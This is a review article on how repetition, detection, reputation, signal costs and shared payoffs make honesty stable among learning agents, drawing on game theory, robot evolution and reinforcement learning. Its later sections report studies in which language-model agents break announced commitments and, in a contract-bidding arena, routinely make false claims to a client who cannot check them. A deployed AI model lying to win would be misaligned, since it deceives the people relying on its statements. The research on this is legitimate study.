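# Environmental features that make honesty the winning strategy in learned multi-agent populations

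## What honesty is and when it pays

In the study of communication, an agent is honest when its messages match what it knows or intends to do. Much communication between rivals is reliable enough to act on, which is a long-standing puzzle. When one agent knows something another needs and the two want different outcomes, the informed agent can often gain by misreporting. If natural selection, imitation or training tends to spread behavior that benefits the agent, lying should spread too.

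Hurd (2010), in *Honest Signaling*, dates the puzzle of why animals signal honestly to the 1970s. Earlier students of animal behaviour had assumed that signals benefit both sides. Gene-centred accounts of evolution made that hard to believe, since a weak animal that signals its weakness invites attack. But if every animal signals great strength, receivers should evolve to ignore the signal. Whether signals stay honest depends largely on the environment: how much a lie harms the liar, whether the same agents meet again, who can see the lie, how widely news of it spreads, and whether the liar can find new partners or take a new name. Evolutionary game theory, tournaments between computer programs, multi-agent reinforcement learning and experiments with language-model agents all help explain how these features work.

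### Senders, receivers and lies

In the basic setting, a sender who knows the state of the world sends a message to a receiver, who acts on it without seeing the state. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, uses this model to define lying. Some messages have an accepted meaning of the form "the state is one of these". Such a message is true if the actual state is among those listed and a lie if it is not. It is the whole truth if it lists only the actual state. An honest strategy never sends a lie. A seller who says that a car runs without mentioning that it burns oil has told the truth, but not the whole truth.

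Deception differs from lying in that it depends on what the receiver ends up believing. In Sobel's terms, a sender deceives by leading the receiver to beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have produced. A receiver who expects exaggeration and discounts it can therefore be lied to without ending up worse informed. A true statement can also deceive, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) shows. John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, and she answers that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks. Her answer is true but suggests that she hasn't seen him, when in fact she went on a date with him the night before.

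Philosophers traditionally define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. This definition is hard to apply to populations of learning agents because it requires an intention and a person to receive the statement. The encyclopedia's entry lists robots, along with goldfish and dogs, among the things one cannot lie to. Biologists avoid this difficulty by defining deception by its effects. In the definition that Hurd adopts, a signal is deceptive if it draws a response that benefits the signaller and that would have suited the receiver if the signaller's state had been different.

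For learning populations, we can combine parts of these definitions and define a lie as a message that misstates what the sender knows or intends and benefits the sender if the receiver believes it. This definition doesn't depend on motive, so it applies to a bird, a forty-line program or a language model. It excludes Mary's answer to John, and an environment that punishes only false statements will leave answers like hers unpunished.

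Honesty in a population is also a matter of degree. Hurd compares a signal that some senders abuse to $20 bills in a city where 5% of them are counterfeit, so shops give only $19 for each. People still accept the bills, and forgers still profit, even though anyone who knows the odds isn't exactly fooled.

Many of the messages in the experiments are cheap talk, meaning they are free to send, non-binding and impossible to check. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that adding a cheap-talk channel to a game never removes an equilibrium. Any outcome that was stable without the channel remains stable when senders send meaningless messages and receivers ignore them.

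### Broken promises, and the difference between honesty and cooperation

An agent can lie about a fact, as when a seller overstates the quality of goods, or about an intention, as when it announces one action while planning another. The facts it lies about can include its own past behaviour. *The Evolution of Lying in a Spatially-Explicit Prisoner's Dilemma Model* (2026) lets truthfulness about past behaviour evolve in a population whose members choose between cooperating and defecting.

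Lies about intentions are easier to count, because an experimenter can compare the announcement with the action. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for nine language models in six standard games and found that the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. But the experimenters had assigned those announcements, so the figure measures how readily the models abandon a stated commitment and is weak evidence of how often they lie about their own plans.

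In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had each agent write a private plan, then make a public announcement, then act. An agent whose plan already contradicted its announcement had misstated its intention. One that planned and announced the same thing but did something else had changed its mind. The two can look the same to an observer who sees only the announcement and the action. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 broke its word in a game where one player must volunteer to take a loss for everybody, its private plan already included the breach in only 4.5% of cases. The share was above 90% in the games with the most broken promises. These figures describe written plans, which need not reflect the computation that produced the action.

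Cooperation is also different from honesty. It means accepting a loss, or passing up a gain, to benefit others, and an agent can do that while misreporting its plans. *When Agents Lie* includes the Diner's Dilemma, a game in which a table splits the bill equally and everyone is tempted to order the expensive dish. Groups of Meta's Llama-4-Maverick broke their announcements 98.4% of the time. They announced the expensive order and then chose the cheap one, earning 2.99 each on average, close to the 3.00 available from full cooperation. Groups of GPT-5.2 broke theirs almost as often, at 96.7%, but ordered the expensive dish and earned 2.00. The two sets of groups were therefore at opposite extremes in cooperation despite keeping their promises at nearly the same rate.

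The Llama agents had no obvious gain from their false announcements, so many of these were misstatements rather than lies under the payoff-based definition. An agent can also be honest but uncooperative, if it announces that it will defect and then does. This distinction matters because much of the literature measures only cooperation. Shi and colleagues note that a recent benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues tests whether cooperation lasts but does not record whether agents keep their commitments. Results on cooperation still bear on honesty where the mechanism is the same, as when a partner's threat to leave deters both cheating and lying, but this has to be argued in each case.

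### Equilibrium, evolution and learning

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs Garrido-Merchán uses, two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other agent does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both agents would earn more if they both cooperated.

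A strategy s is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can displace it once nearly everyone uses it. For every alternative t, either s must earn more against s than t does, or the two must earn the same against s and s must earn more against t than t does. Every evolutionarily stable strategy is a Nash equilibrium, but many Nash equilibria are not evolutionarily stable.

Replicator dynamics are equations that describe how the shares of different strategies in a population change over time. Each strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff, so the share rises when the strategy earns more than average and falls when it earns less. A strategy with a share of zero stays at zero, so these equations alone can't introduce honesty into a population that has none. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) applies them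 to populations of language-model agents, where each persona's share changes according to its expected payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

In reinforcement learning, a single agent tries actions, receives rewards, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents do this at once, so each faces an environment that changes as the others learn. This kind of learning has a mathematical link to evolution. Garrido-Merchán sets out a theorem of Börgers and Sarin about a simple learner that raises the probability of the action it just took in proportion to the payoff. As the learning steps shrink, the learner's behaviour over any fixed stretch of time comes to follow the replicator equation, a standard model of evolution. The correspondence is looser for large neural networks.

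Language-model agents can also change their behaviour while their trained weights stay fixed. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), an agent's strategy is a written set of instructions. After each session, the agent reviews the transcript to work out what won or lost, then rewrites the instructions. The agents bid for contracts from a client who sees their claims but not their real capabilities, so they are senders who may lie about facts.

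### Three things "honesty wins" can mean

Honesty may be stable once it is common, meaning that a lone liar in an honest population does worse than its neighbours and either dies out or becomes honest. Nash equilibrium and evolutionary stability both describe this kind of stability.

Honesty may also be able to spread when rare, which is a separate and often harder condition to meet. Suppose buyers have learned to ignore every claim sellers make. A newly honest seller earns the same as the liars, because nobody is listening. Honesty in such a market could be stable once established and still have no way of getting started.

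Learning agents may reach an honest equilibrium, but the same game can also have a dishonest one. Which one a given learning process reaches may depend on where the agents start and how they explore. The set of starting points that lead to an outcome is called its basin of attraction.

Evidence that learning first moves toward a strategy is easily mistaken for evidence that the strategy is stable. Ying and colleagues describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy in their bidding games, but they let each agent revise its instructions only once, after one session. That can show which way learning moves at first. To show stability, they would have had to place a few honest bidders among established deceivers and see whether honesty spread.

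### A seller who could lie

A small example shows what honesty's stability depends on. A seller deals with the same buyer over repeated rounds, and the buyer cannot judge quality before paying. An honest sale earns the seller 2. A false claim about quality, if believed, adds g = 3, for a total of 5 in that round. The buyer discovers a lie with probability q and then never buys again. The continuation probability δ is the chance of another round, or equivalently the weight the seller puts on the next round relative to this one.

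A seller who is always honest can expect

V = 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

Now compare one lie with one honest sale, each followed by honesty for as long as trade lasts. The honest sale brings 2 + δV. The lie brings 2 + g + (1 − q)δV, because trade continues only if the buyer fails to notice. Honesty pays when the first is at least as large as the second, that is, when

g ≤ q · δ · 2/(1 − δ).

The left side is the immediate gain from lying, and the right side is the chance of discovery multiplied by the value of the trade lost if the lie is discovered. With δ = 0.9 that trade is worth 18, so q must be at least 3/18, or 1/6. With δ = 0.5 it is worth only 2, which is less than the gain of 3 from a single lie, so the condition fails even if detection is certain.

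| Continuation probability δ | Value of future trade | Smallest q that makes honesty pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | none |
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 1/2 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 1/6 |
| 0.99 | 198 | 1/66 |

A seller who lies in every round faces the same threshold and expects to earn 5/(1 − δ(1 − q)). At δ = 0.9 and q = 1/6, this is 20, the same as the honest seller earns. With the same δ, the liar earns about 26 at q = 0.1 and about 13.5 at q = 0.3.

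Garrido-Merchán does the corresponding calculation for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where each agent sees every defection and responds by defecting forever. Cooperation holds when δ is at least 1/2. For trained agents, δ is the discount factor, which the experimenter usually sets. If one experiment reports defection at δ = 0.4 and another reports cooperation at δ = 0.6, the difference may therefore only reflect which side of the threshold each δ falls on.

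Each feature of the environment changes some part of the inequality. Costs of lying reduce the gain, g. If every false claim costs the seller 1 to produce, whether or not anyone notices, g drops to 2 and the required q at δ = 0.9 drops from 1/6 to 1/9. A staked warrant, which is a deposit the seller forfeits if exposed, increases the loss instead. Repeated dealings raise δ, which increases the value of the trade at risk.

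Observability raises q, the chance that a lie is noticed, and q need not be large. *Lies and consequences* analyses a sender and a receiver with partly aligned interests, and shows that full honesty can be an equilibrium even when the receiver has only a small chance of privately noticing a false claim. But someone has to notice the lies, and that may take considerable effort. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (2026) models deceivers, truth-tellers and investigators, with separate terms for the benefit of deceiving, its intrinsic cost, the cost of checking and the penalty for exposure. An investigator who checks a truth-teller incurs the cost of checking and finds no lie. So as a population becomes more honest, its members have less incentive to keep q high.

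Reputation, partner choice and lasting identities change how much a liar loses after detection. With reputation, a seller who serves five buyers each round and lies to one of them could lose all five if that one finds out. The trade at risk is then five times as large, and honesty becomes possible even at δ = 0.5, provided q is at least 0.3. Partner choice makes the threat of leaving credible. A buyer with nowhere else to go may keep buying after an exposed lie, and then the right side of the inequality is zero. Lasting identities stop the seller from escaping the loss. If an exposed seller can sit out one round and return under a new name (known as whitewashing), it loses only one discounted sale, worth 1.8 at δ = 0.9. This is less than the 3 gained by lying, so even certain detection would not deter the lie.

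The example assumes that an honest seller never comes under suspicion, which favors honesty. Garrido-Merchán notes that where agents observe one another only through noise, any rule that punishes cheats must sometimes punish the innocent. If the buyer mistakes 5% of honest sales for dishonest ones, the honest seller's expected earnings at δ = 0.9 fall from 20 to about 13.8. The seller then has less to lose by lying, and honesty no longer fully protects the seller from losing the buyer. Together, these effects raise the smallest q that makes honesty pay from 1/6 (about 0.17) to about 0.29.

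## What agents learn when lying is free

In the simplest environment, nobody keeps a record of past messages, checks them or punishes false ones. The detection probability q in the seller's inequality is then zero, so lying is the better strategy whenever there is anything to gain from it. Messages can still carry information. A receiver who knows what the sender wants can allow for that when interpreting a message, and how much information gets through depends on how far the two agents' interests diverge.

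### What a biased sender can still convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what cheap talk can achieve between agents who partly disagree. In the standard example, the state θ is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The sender sees θ and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action a. The receiver loses (a − θ)², so it wants a to equal θ. The sender loses (a − θ − b)², so it wants a to equal θ + b, where b is the sender's bias. An adviser who wants clients to spend slightly more than is good for them has a small positive b.

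If the receiver believed every report, the sender would report θ + b instead of θ. A receiver who expected this would subtract b, and the sender would then do better by adding 2b. Exact reports therefore can't be both truthful and believed. In equilibrium, the sender divides the range into intervals and reveals only which interval θ falls in. The sender can then no longer exaggerate slightly, because the smallest exaggeration is to report the next interval, which may move the receiver further than the sender wants.

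The lengths of the intervals follow from the sender's incentives at the boundaries. A sender whose θ lies exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages. The receiver answers each message with the midpoint of its interval, so θ + b has to lie halfway between the two midpoints. That happens only if each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If there are N intervals and the lowest has length x, the lengths add up to 1 when

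Nx + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

Since x must be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. The largest N that meets this condition gives the most informative equilibrium, and before the sender has seen θ, both agents prefer it to the others.

When b = 0.05, three intervals give 0.6, which passes, and four give 1.2, which fails. The three intervals run from 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47 and 0.47 to 1, and the receiver responds with 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73 respectively. Messages are vaguest at the top, where the receiver most suspects exaggeration. The three messages still cut the receiver's expected squared error by about 81% compared with having no information.

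With b = 0.25, even two intervals give exactly 1, so they fail. The receiver ignores every message and chooses 0.5, which game theorists call a babbling equilibrium. It exists at every level of bias, including zero, but at b = 0.25 and above it is the only equilibrium.

The analysis determines how much information the sender conveys, but not whether the messages are true. In the same equilibrium, a sender could truthfully but imprecisely say "θ is below 0.13", or could report inflated numbers that the receiver has learned to discount. Experiments based on this game therefore measure how informative messages are, which is related to honesty but not the same.

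### Reinforcement learners in the same game

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) let two simple reinforcement learners find their strategies by trial and error, whereas equilibrium analysis assumes that each agent already understands the other's strategy. The state could take six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and the sender had six symbols that initially had no meaning. Each learner kept a table of the rewards its choices had brought and picked the better ones more often, experimenting less over time. Apart from this table, neither had any memory of earlier rounds, so the pair represented a large population of strangers. They ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5.

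Most runs ended at a Nash equilibrium, and messages carried less information as the bias b grew. Between b = 0.1 and b = 0.3, the programs reached either the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative. Above 0.3, the only equilibrium in this six-state version is babbling, and the messages carried no information.

When the bias b is below 0.1, full revelation is an equilibrium, because a sender that reveals the exact state misses its preferred action by b, while one that claims the next state up misses by 0.2 − b, which is more. Yet the programs revealed everything only when the bias was almost zero, and at b = 0.05 they settled on a coarser equilibrium. Longer experimentation brought them closer to the most informative outcome.

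In one variation, where low states were more common than high ones, the sender gained and the receiver ended up worse off than if it had ignored the sender. Equilibrium theory rules out such a loss for the receiver, and Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation for it. The result suggests that a learning receiver can remain exploitable in a game where a fully rational one would stop listening.

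Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, studied a similar sender facing a more capable receiver, one that knows the sender's current strategy and always responds optimally, much as an experienced user might read a recommendation system. They proved that when interests conflict by more than a small amount, set by the spacing of the states, learning never settles on any equilibrium. Since the sender's strategy could settle only near an equilibrium, it never settles at all.

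In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender instead lumps the highest states together under one or a few messages. It nearly reveals each lower state, but the meanings of the messages keep changing. In each state the sender gains by using the message for a higher one, so it shifts to higher messages until it hardly ever sends the lowest. The receiver then treats the lowest message as uninformative and responds with an intermediate action. This action suits the sender in the middle states, so it starts sending the lowest message there, and the cycle continues.

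Both agents nevertheless earned more than in the best equilibrium of the original game. The receiver did well because it kept up as the messages changed meaning. Anyone relying on the old meanings would have been misled, so the communication was informative but not honest in the ordinary sense.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether communication settles down, but their set-ups differ. In Condorelli and Furlan's study, experimentation falls to zero over time, and the receiver learns alongside the sender. In the proof by Calvano and colleagues, the sender always keeps experimenting a little, and the receiver adapts at once. Neither study tests which difference matters. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a receiver that adapts more slowly than the sender would get less information, and that communication might collapse into babbling.

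Experimentation can give a sender a reason to exaggerate even when it and the receiver want exactly the same thing. If the sender occasionally sends random messages, a sensible receiver discounts each message and chooses an action closer to the average. The sender then does better by overstating extreme states to compensate. In simulations with no bias, Calvano and colleagues found that senders starting from babbling always reached at least 98% of the possible gain, but never all of it. When the researchers reduced experimentation very slowly, the sender nearly always reached full revelation. With a biased sender, the same slow schedule eventually made the sender's outcome worse, so a designer can't choose the best schedule without knowing whether the agents' interests conflict.

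### Bargaining with cheap talk

An earlier experiment reached a more pessimistic conclusion. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of neural networks to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent knew only its own value for each item. The agents took turns until one accepted the other's latest proposal. If they ran out of time, both got nothing.

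Some pairs of agents could see each other's proposals, which were binding because an accepted proposal determined the split. Other pairs kept their proposals hidden and could exchange only strings of arbitrary symbols, a form of cheap talk. Cao and colleagues also varied the reward. Self-interested agents received the value of their own items, while "prosocial" agents received the sum of both agents' values.

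Self-interested agents learned to bargain when they could see proposals. When they had only cheap talk, they captured 75% of the value available to the pair, about the same as the 77% they captured with no communication. They mostly repeated a single symbol, and one agent or the other took all the items. Prosocial agents captured 99% with cheap talk and 95% without it.

Cao and colleagues tested whether the symbols meant anything by training a classifier to guess the agents' hidden values from their messages. Guesses made without the messages were right 20% of the time. For self-interested pairs, the classifier was right 21% of the time for one agent and 25% for the other. For prosocial pairs, it was right 26% of the time for the agent that moved first and 81% for its partner, so the second agent had learned to describe its values and the first to listen.

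The self-interested agents had no reason to trust each other, but they didn't lie successfully either. Their messages carried almost no information for a receiver to believe. When nothing supports honesty, a breakdown of communication is as natural an outcome as widespread deceit, because an agent gains nothing by lying to a receiver that ignores its messages.

Cao and colleagues took their results as evidence that language needs cooperation to emerge. They also read the 1982 theory as predicting no communication once interests diverge by a finite amount, but the example with b = 0.05 shows that this reading is too strong. In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) tested whether language needs cooperation, using a game with an adjustable degree of conflict. Agents trained with standard learning algorithms learned to communicate when their interests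 partly conflicted, and they communicated more as their interests overlapped more. The failure in the bargaining game therefore doesn't carry over to all self-interested learners. Cao and colleagues suspected that repeated dealings, with the threat of punishment, would make cheap talk more credible.

Much of the research on artificial agents that invent languages leaves out any incentive to lie. In the representative studies that *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes, all the agents share one reward. These agents often communicate well, but they gain nothing by misleading each other, so their success is not evidence that agents stay honest when lying would benefit them.

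### Shared payoffs

Sharing payoffs is the most direct way to make honesty pay, because it removes the motive to lie. Suppose the sender in the 1982 game also cares about the receiver's loss, with weight w. It now wants to minimise

(a − θ − b)² + w(a − θ)²,

and its preferred action becomes θ + b/(1 + w). Caring about the receiver therefore shrinks the bias. With b = 0.25 and w = 1, the bias falls to 0.125, and two intervals become possible where there was only babbling before. If the receiver is rewarded in the same way, both agents want the same action and the conflict disappears. This is the position of the prosocial bargainers.

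Evolution can align interests through relatedness or through selection between groups. In 2007 Floreano and colleagues tested both in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*. Colonies of ten robots searched an arena for food and had to avoid a poison source that looked the same from a distance. Each robot could emit blue light that the others could see. The robots' neural controllers evolved over 500 generations. In some colonies the robots were genetically alike, and in others they were unrelated. The experimenters bred each new generation from either the most successful individuals or the most successful colonies.

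Helpful signals about food evolved readily in robot colonies when members were genetically similar or when selection acted on whole colonies. When the robots were unrelated and competed as individuals, deceptive signals evolved and colony performance fell. A robot that misleads a clone harms a robot with the same genes, and one that misleads a colony-mate under colony selection lowers its own chance of reproducing. Neither applies to unrelated robots selected as individuals. The task and the signals were the same throughout, so the difference came from relatedness and the level of selection.

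Competing robots can also withhold information rather than falsify it. In *The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009), robots at first emitted light at random. Because successful robots gathered around the food, the light was brightest there and gave its location away. Robots that emitted less light near the food kept more of the food for themselves, and this behaviour spread. As the light became a poorer guide to food, concealing it brought less advantage, so selection for concealment weakened and the robots never became completely uninformative. An environment that penalised only false signals would not have stopped this suppression.

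Shared payoffs work only if they cover everyone involved. Cao and colleagues also trained one self-interested agent against a mixed community, then tested it against the prosocial members. Using the cheap-talk channel, it earned between 97% and 100% of its maximum possible payoff. These figures measure how the agents divided the items, not whether anyone lied, but they show how much a partner that doesn't share a generous agent's reward can take from it. Members of a team rewarded as a unit may also be honest with each other and still gain by deceiving outsiders.

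### Language models bidding for contracts

Language-model agents don't have to invent a language, so their false statements are easier to identify. In the Bidding Arena, built by Ying and colleagues, such agents have opposed payoffs and their claims can't be checked. It has 50 scenarios, each with a client's requirements and two bidders' private profiles. In one, a clothing brand wants a website for at most $5,000 within 14 days. A junior developer can do it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, and a senior one needs only 10 days but charges at least $6,500, so neither can honestly claim to meet both requirements.

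Six models acted as bidders. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the client and chose a winner from the bidders' statements alone, and a separate GPT-4o auditor compared those statements with the private profiles. The table gives results for prompts that didn't mention lying, before and after a bidder reviewed its performance and rewrote its strategy. The third column gives the share of sessions with at least one false claim, and the fourth gives the share of turns with at least one.

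| Model | Contracts won | Sessions with a false claim | Turns with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% |
| Grok-4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% |

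The models made false claims in at least 84% of sessions before they revised anything, so revision spread falsehoods across more of the conversation rather than making honest bidders dishonest. Win rates rose much more steeply than the share of the conversation containing falsehoods. Part of the rise in win rates could come from other improvements in persuasion.

The low starting win rates are also hard to interpret. The client had to choose one of two bidders, so the bidders' win rates should add up to 100%. They do in the multi-turn debates, but in the single-pitch format, which supplied the "before" figures, they add up to at most 12%. Ying and colleagues don't explain the gap. Some of the apparent improvement may come from whatever kept both bidders' initial win rates so low.

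Other comparisons in the same study give little evidence that bidders who lie more win more. In debates between Kimi and Qwen, Kimi won 80% of contracts under the ordinary prompt and 66% when both had explicit permission to lie. In a smaller test with three models and ten scenarios, Ying and colleagues told some bidders to revise their strategies honestly because exposure would ruin their reputation. Gemini won every contract after this advice. But the bidders told to be honest still made false claims in about 40% of turns, and Gemini and Kimi made more separate false claims per session than bidders given no such advice. The test therefore compares styles of deception and can't show how a truthful bidder would do.

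Deceptive strategies transferred better to new scenarios than honest ones. After deception-guided revision in one scenario, Gemini and Qwen won all the contracts in nine others, while Qwen won 67% after honesty-guided revision. This makes sense when the client can't verify anything, because a deceptive bidder can promise to meet any requirement, while an honest one has to find a real strength that suits each job.

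Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is evolutionarily stable, but a single round of strategy revision can't establish that. Only one of the two bidders revised its strategy, and the client never learned from its choices because no project was delivered late or over budget.

Whether lying is stable among bidders depends on how the client responds. If the client believes whatever it is told, a bidder who falsely promises to meet the requirements will tend to beat one who admits falling short, so lying could well be stable. But a client who learned that every bidder makes the same promises would ignore them. Honest and dishonest bidders would then earn the same, so deception would not be evolutionarily stable. The Bidding Arena supports the narrower conclusion that current language models readily lie to a client who can't check their claims, and that a single round of reflection on winning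 and losing doesn't make them stop.

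## Costs that fall on liars

The bidders in the Bidding Arena lost nothing by making a false claim, either when they made it or after the client had chosen. Attaching a cost to false claims makes lying less profitable, and this can work even between strangers who meet only once. Biologists have argued since the 1970s about what form the cost has to take. Most of their evidence concerns honesty about facts, such as an animal's strength or hunger, rather than cooperation.

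### The handicap principle

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that animal signals are honest because they are costly. In his view, a peacock's train is a handicap that only a healthy male can bear, so a peahen can trust it. Zahavi thought the waste itself made the signal honest. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2023), in *The trade-offs of honest and dishonest signals*, quote his rule that "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly".

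Many biologists doubted this until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in which costly signals were honest and stable. *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) gives a compact version of the model. A male of quality v, between 0.2 and 0.8, chooses how strongly to display, s. Displaying multiplies his chance of survival by vˢ, which falls faster for weak males than for strong ones as s rises. A female chooses her willingness to mate, x, and does best when x matches the male's quality. The male's payoff is x^0.3 · vˢ.

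In the honest equilibrium, the weakest male doesn't display, and displays increase with quality, up to s = 0.59 for the best male. Displaying at that level reduces the best male's survival by 12%. If the weakest male copied him, x would rise from 0.2 to 0.8, which alone would multiply the weakest male's payoff by 1.52. But his survival would drop by 61%, so his overall payoff would fall by 42%.

### The cost of lying

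The weak male is honest because he would lose 61% by copying the best male. The 12% that the best male loses doesn't deter anyone from lying. Lachmann and colleagues separated the two costs with an extreme example, in which a display has no cost up to the male's true quality and is lethal above it. Every male then displays his true quality at no cost. The cost doesn't have to jump, as long as it rises steeply just above the sender's true quality. For Grafen's game, they constructed a smooth cost function under which honest males lose less than 0.01.

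Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved a general version of this result. Suppose a sender gets a benefit B(z) from receiving an amount z, and the receiver is willing to give a sender of that quality ẑ. The sender would like more than ẑ. Honesty requires another term in the sender's payoff, T, which cancels the temptation to ask for more. Close to ẑ, it must have the form

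T = D − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …, with ε > 0.

The middle term removes the marginal gain from exaggerating, and the last term makes the honest request the sender's best choice. D is what signalling itself adds to an honest sender's payoff, and the conditions for honesty don't fix its value. Honest signals are costly if D is negative and cost-free if it is zero. D can also be positive, in which case the signal benefits the sender whatever the receiver does. Grafen's honest signals were costly because he also assumed that stronger signals always cost more and that the weakest sender sends no signal and bears no cost.

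Field evidence also counts against the idea that waste is necessary. Számadó and colleagues cite studies in which peacocks' trains did not hinder movement, and males with longer trains took off faster. These measurements can't show what keeps the train honest, because the theory depends on how much a train would harm a weak male who couldn't support it. As Lachmann and colleagues point out, testing this requires altering the signals experimentally. Számadó, Zachar and Penn describe a signalling game in which human players were honest whenever the trade-off between costs and benefits depended on the sender's true condition, whether honest signals were costly, free or profitable.

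The same reasoning predicts where deception will be common. *Why are some animal and human signals honest, while others are deceptive?*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of harmless butterflies that mimic poisonous ones. If harmless butterflies can grow the same wing pattern as easily as poisonous ones, nothing stops them from using it. An animal close to death may also exaggerate its displays, because it has little future to lose.

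Zahavi's view is most convincing when receivers can't check a signal in time. A peahen can't learn whether a male has good genes until her offspring have grown up or died, and by then she can't punish him. The deterrent has to be part of the display, and Lachmann and colleagues expect such signals to be costly. They also accept that honest signals will carry a cost when that cost is the same for every sender, as when a chick's calls attract predators whether or not it is hungry. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025), in *Maynard Smith revisited*, cite an experiment with blue jays in which honesty lasted when signals were costly and disappeared when they cost little. Such costs can deter lying even when the detection probability q is zero, because a liar bears them whether or not anyone notices the lie. Honesty doesn't always require waste, but in some environments a costly signal may be the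 only honest one available.

### The Sir Philip Sidney game

A signaling burden that is the same for everyone can still separate honest senders from liars if the honest ones have more to gain. John Maynard Smith built the Sir Philip Sidney game around this idea in 1991. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) describes it as a game between a child and a parent who has food.

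The child knows whether it is needy or healthy, but the parent doesn't. The child either sends a signal at cost c or stays silent, and the parent then gives up the food or keeps it. A child that eats has a fitness of 1. Without food, a needy child loses a and a healthy one loses the smaller amount b. The parent loses d by feeding the child. Because the two are related, each also values the other's fitness with weight r.

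Suppose a = 0.8, b = 0.3, d = 0.2 and r = 0.5. Feeding a needy child is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the parent, which is more than the 0.2 the parent loses by doing so. Feeding a healthy one is worth only 0.15. The parent therefore wants to feed only needy children, but a healthy child would still like to eat.

If the parent feeds only children that signal, a child that signals gets 1 − c for itself and 0.5 × 0.8 from its parent's fitness, or 1.4 − c in total. The table compares this with the payoff for staying silent.

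| Child | Signals and eats | Stays silent and goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Needy | 1.4 − c | 0.7 |
| Healthy | 1.4 − c | 1.2 |

The needy child signals if c is at most 0.7, and the healthy child stays silent if c is at least 0.2. Honesty is therefore stable when the signal costs between 0.2 and 0.7. In general, the condition is

a ≥ c + rd ≥ b.

The term rd, the harm to the parent weighted by how much the child values it, already discourages bluffing, so the signal has to supply only the rest of the deterrent. If a healthy child's gain b were below 0.1, the signal could be free.

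Honest signalling at these costs can leave everybody worse off than no signalling. Suppose half of all children are needy and a signal costs 0.2. With honest signalling, children average 1.2 and parents 1.275. If children never signalled and parents always fed them, children would average 1.4 and parents 1.3. This is also an equilibrium, since a parent that knows nothing about its child gains 0.275 on average by feeding it, at a cost of 0.2. Carl Bergstrom and colleagues pointed out this problem in 1997, according to Scientific American's *Hunger Game*.

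Learning agents often settle on the silent outcome, in which they give without any signal. Catteeuw and Manderick (2016), in *Honesty and deception in populations of selfish, adaptive individuals*, had 100 simple reinforcement learners play the game with one another. The learners reached the silent outcome across much of the range where honest signalling was stable. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found the same in most of their simulations. These agents cooperate, but they aren't being honest about their needs, because they don't communicate.

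### Why begging is often cheap

Experiments on most bird species have found that begging takes little effort and doesn't attract predators, according to Scientific American, yet parents still respond to it. Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann offered one explanation in *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap*. They showed that honest signals can be free in the Sir Philip Sidney game under very general conditions, and that all participants do better with them than with the costly signals of earlier models. Senders in somewhat different conditions can also share one message, as in the cheap-talk game with intervals, and Lachmann and colleagues note that this can cut signalling costs sharply. Repeated interactions may help as well, since a parent can limit how often a chick may successfully beg. Rich and Zollman (2015) derive the cost of lying from such interactions in *Honesty through repeated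 interactions*.

Begging may also be only partly honest. Suppose that a signal costs 0.1, which is too little for full honesty, and that one child in ten is needy. If only needy children signalled, the parent would feed every child that did, and healthy children would start to bluff. If every child signalled, the parent would stop responding. Kane and Zollman call the equilibrium between these extremes a hybrid equilibrium. In it, every needy child signals, and so do four in nine healthy ones. The parent feeds half of the children that signal and none of the silent ones.

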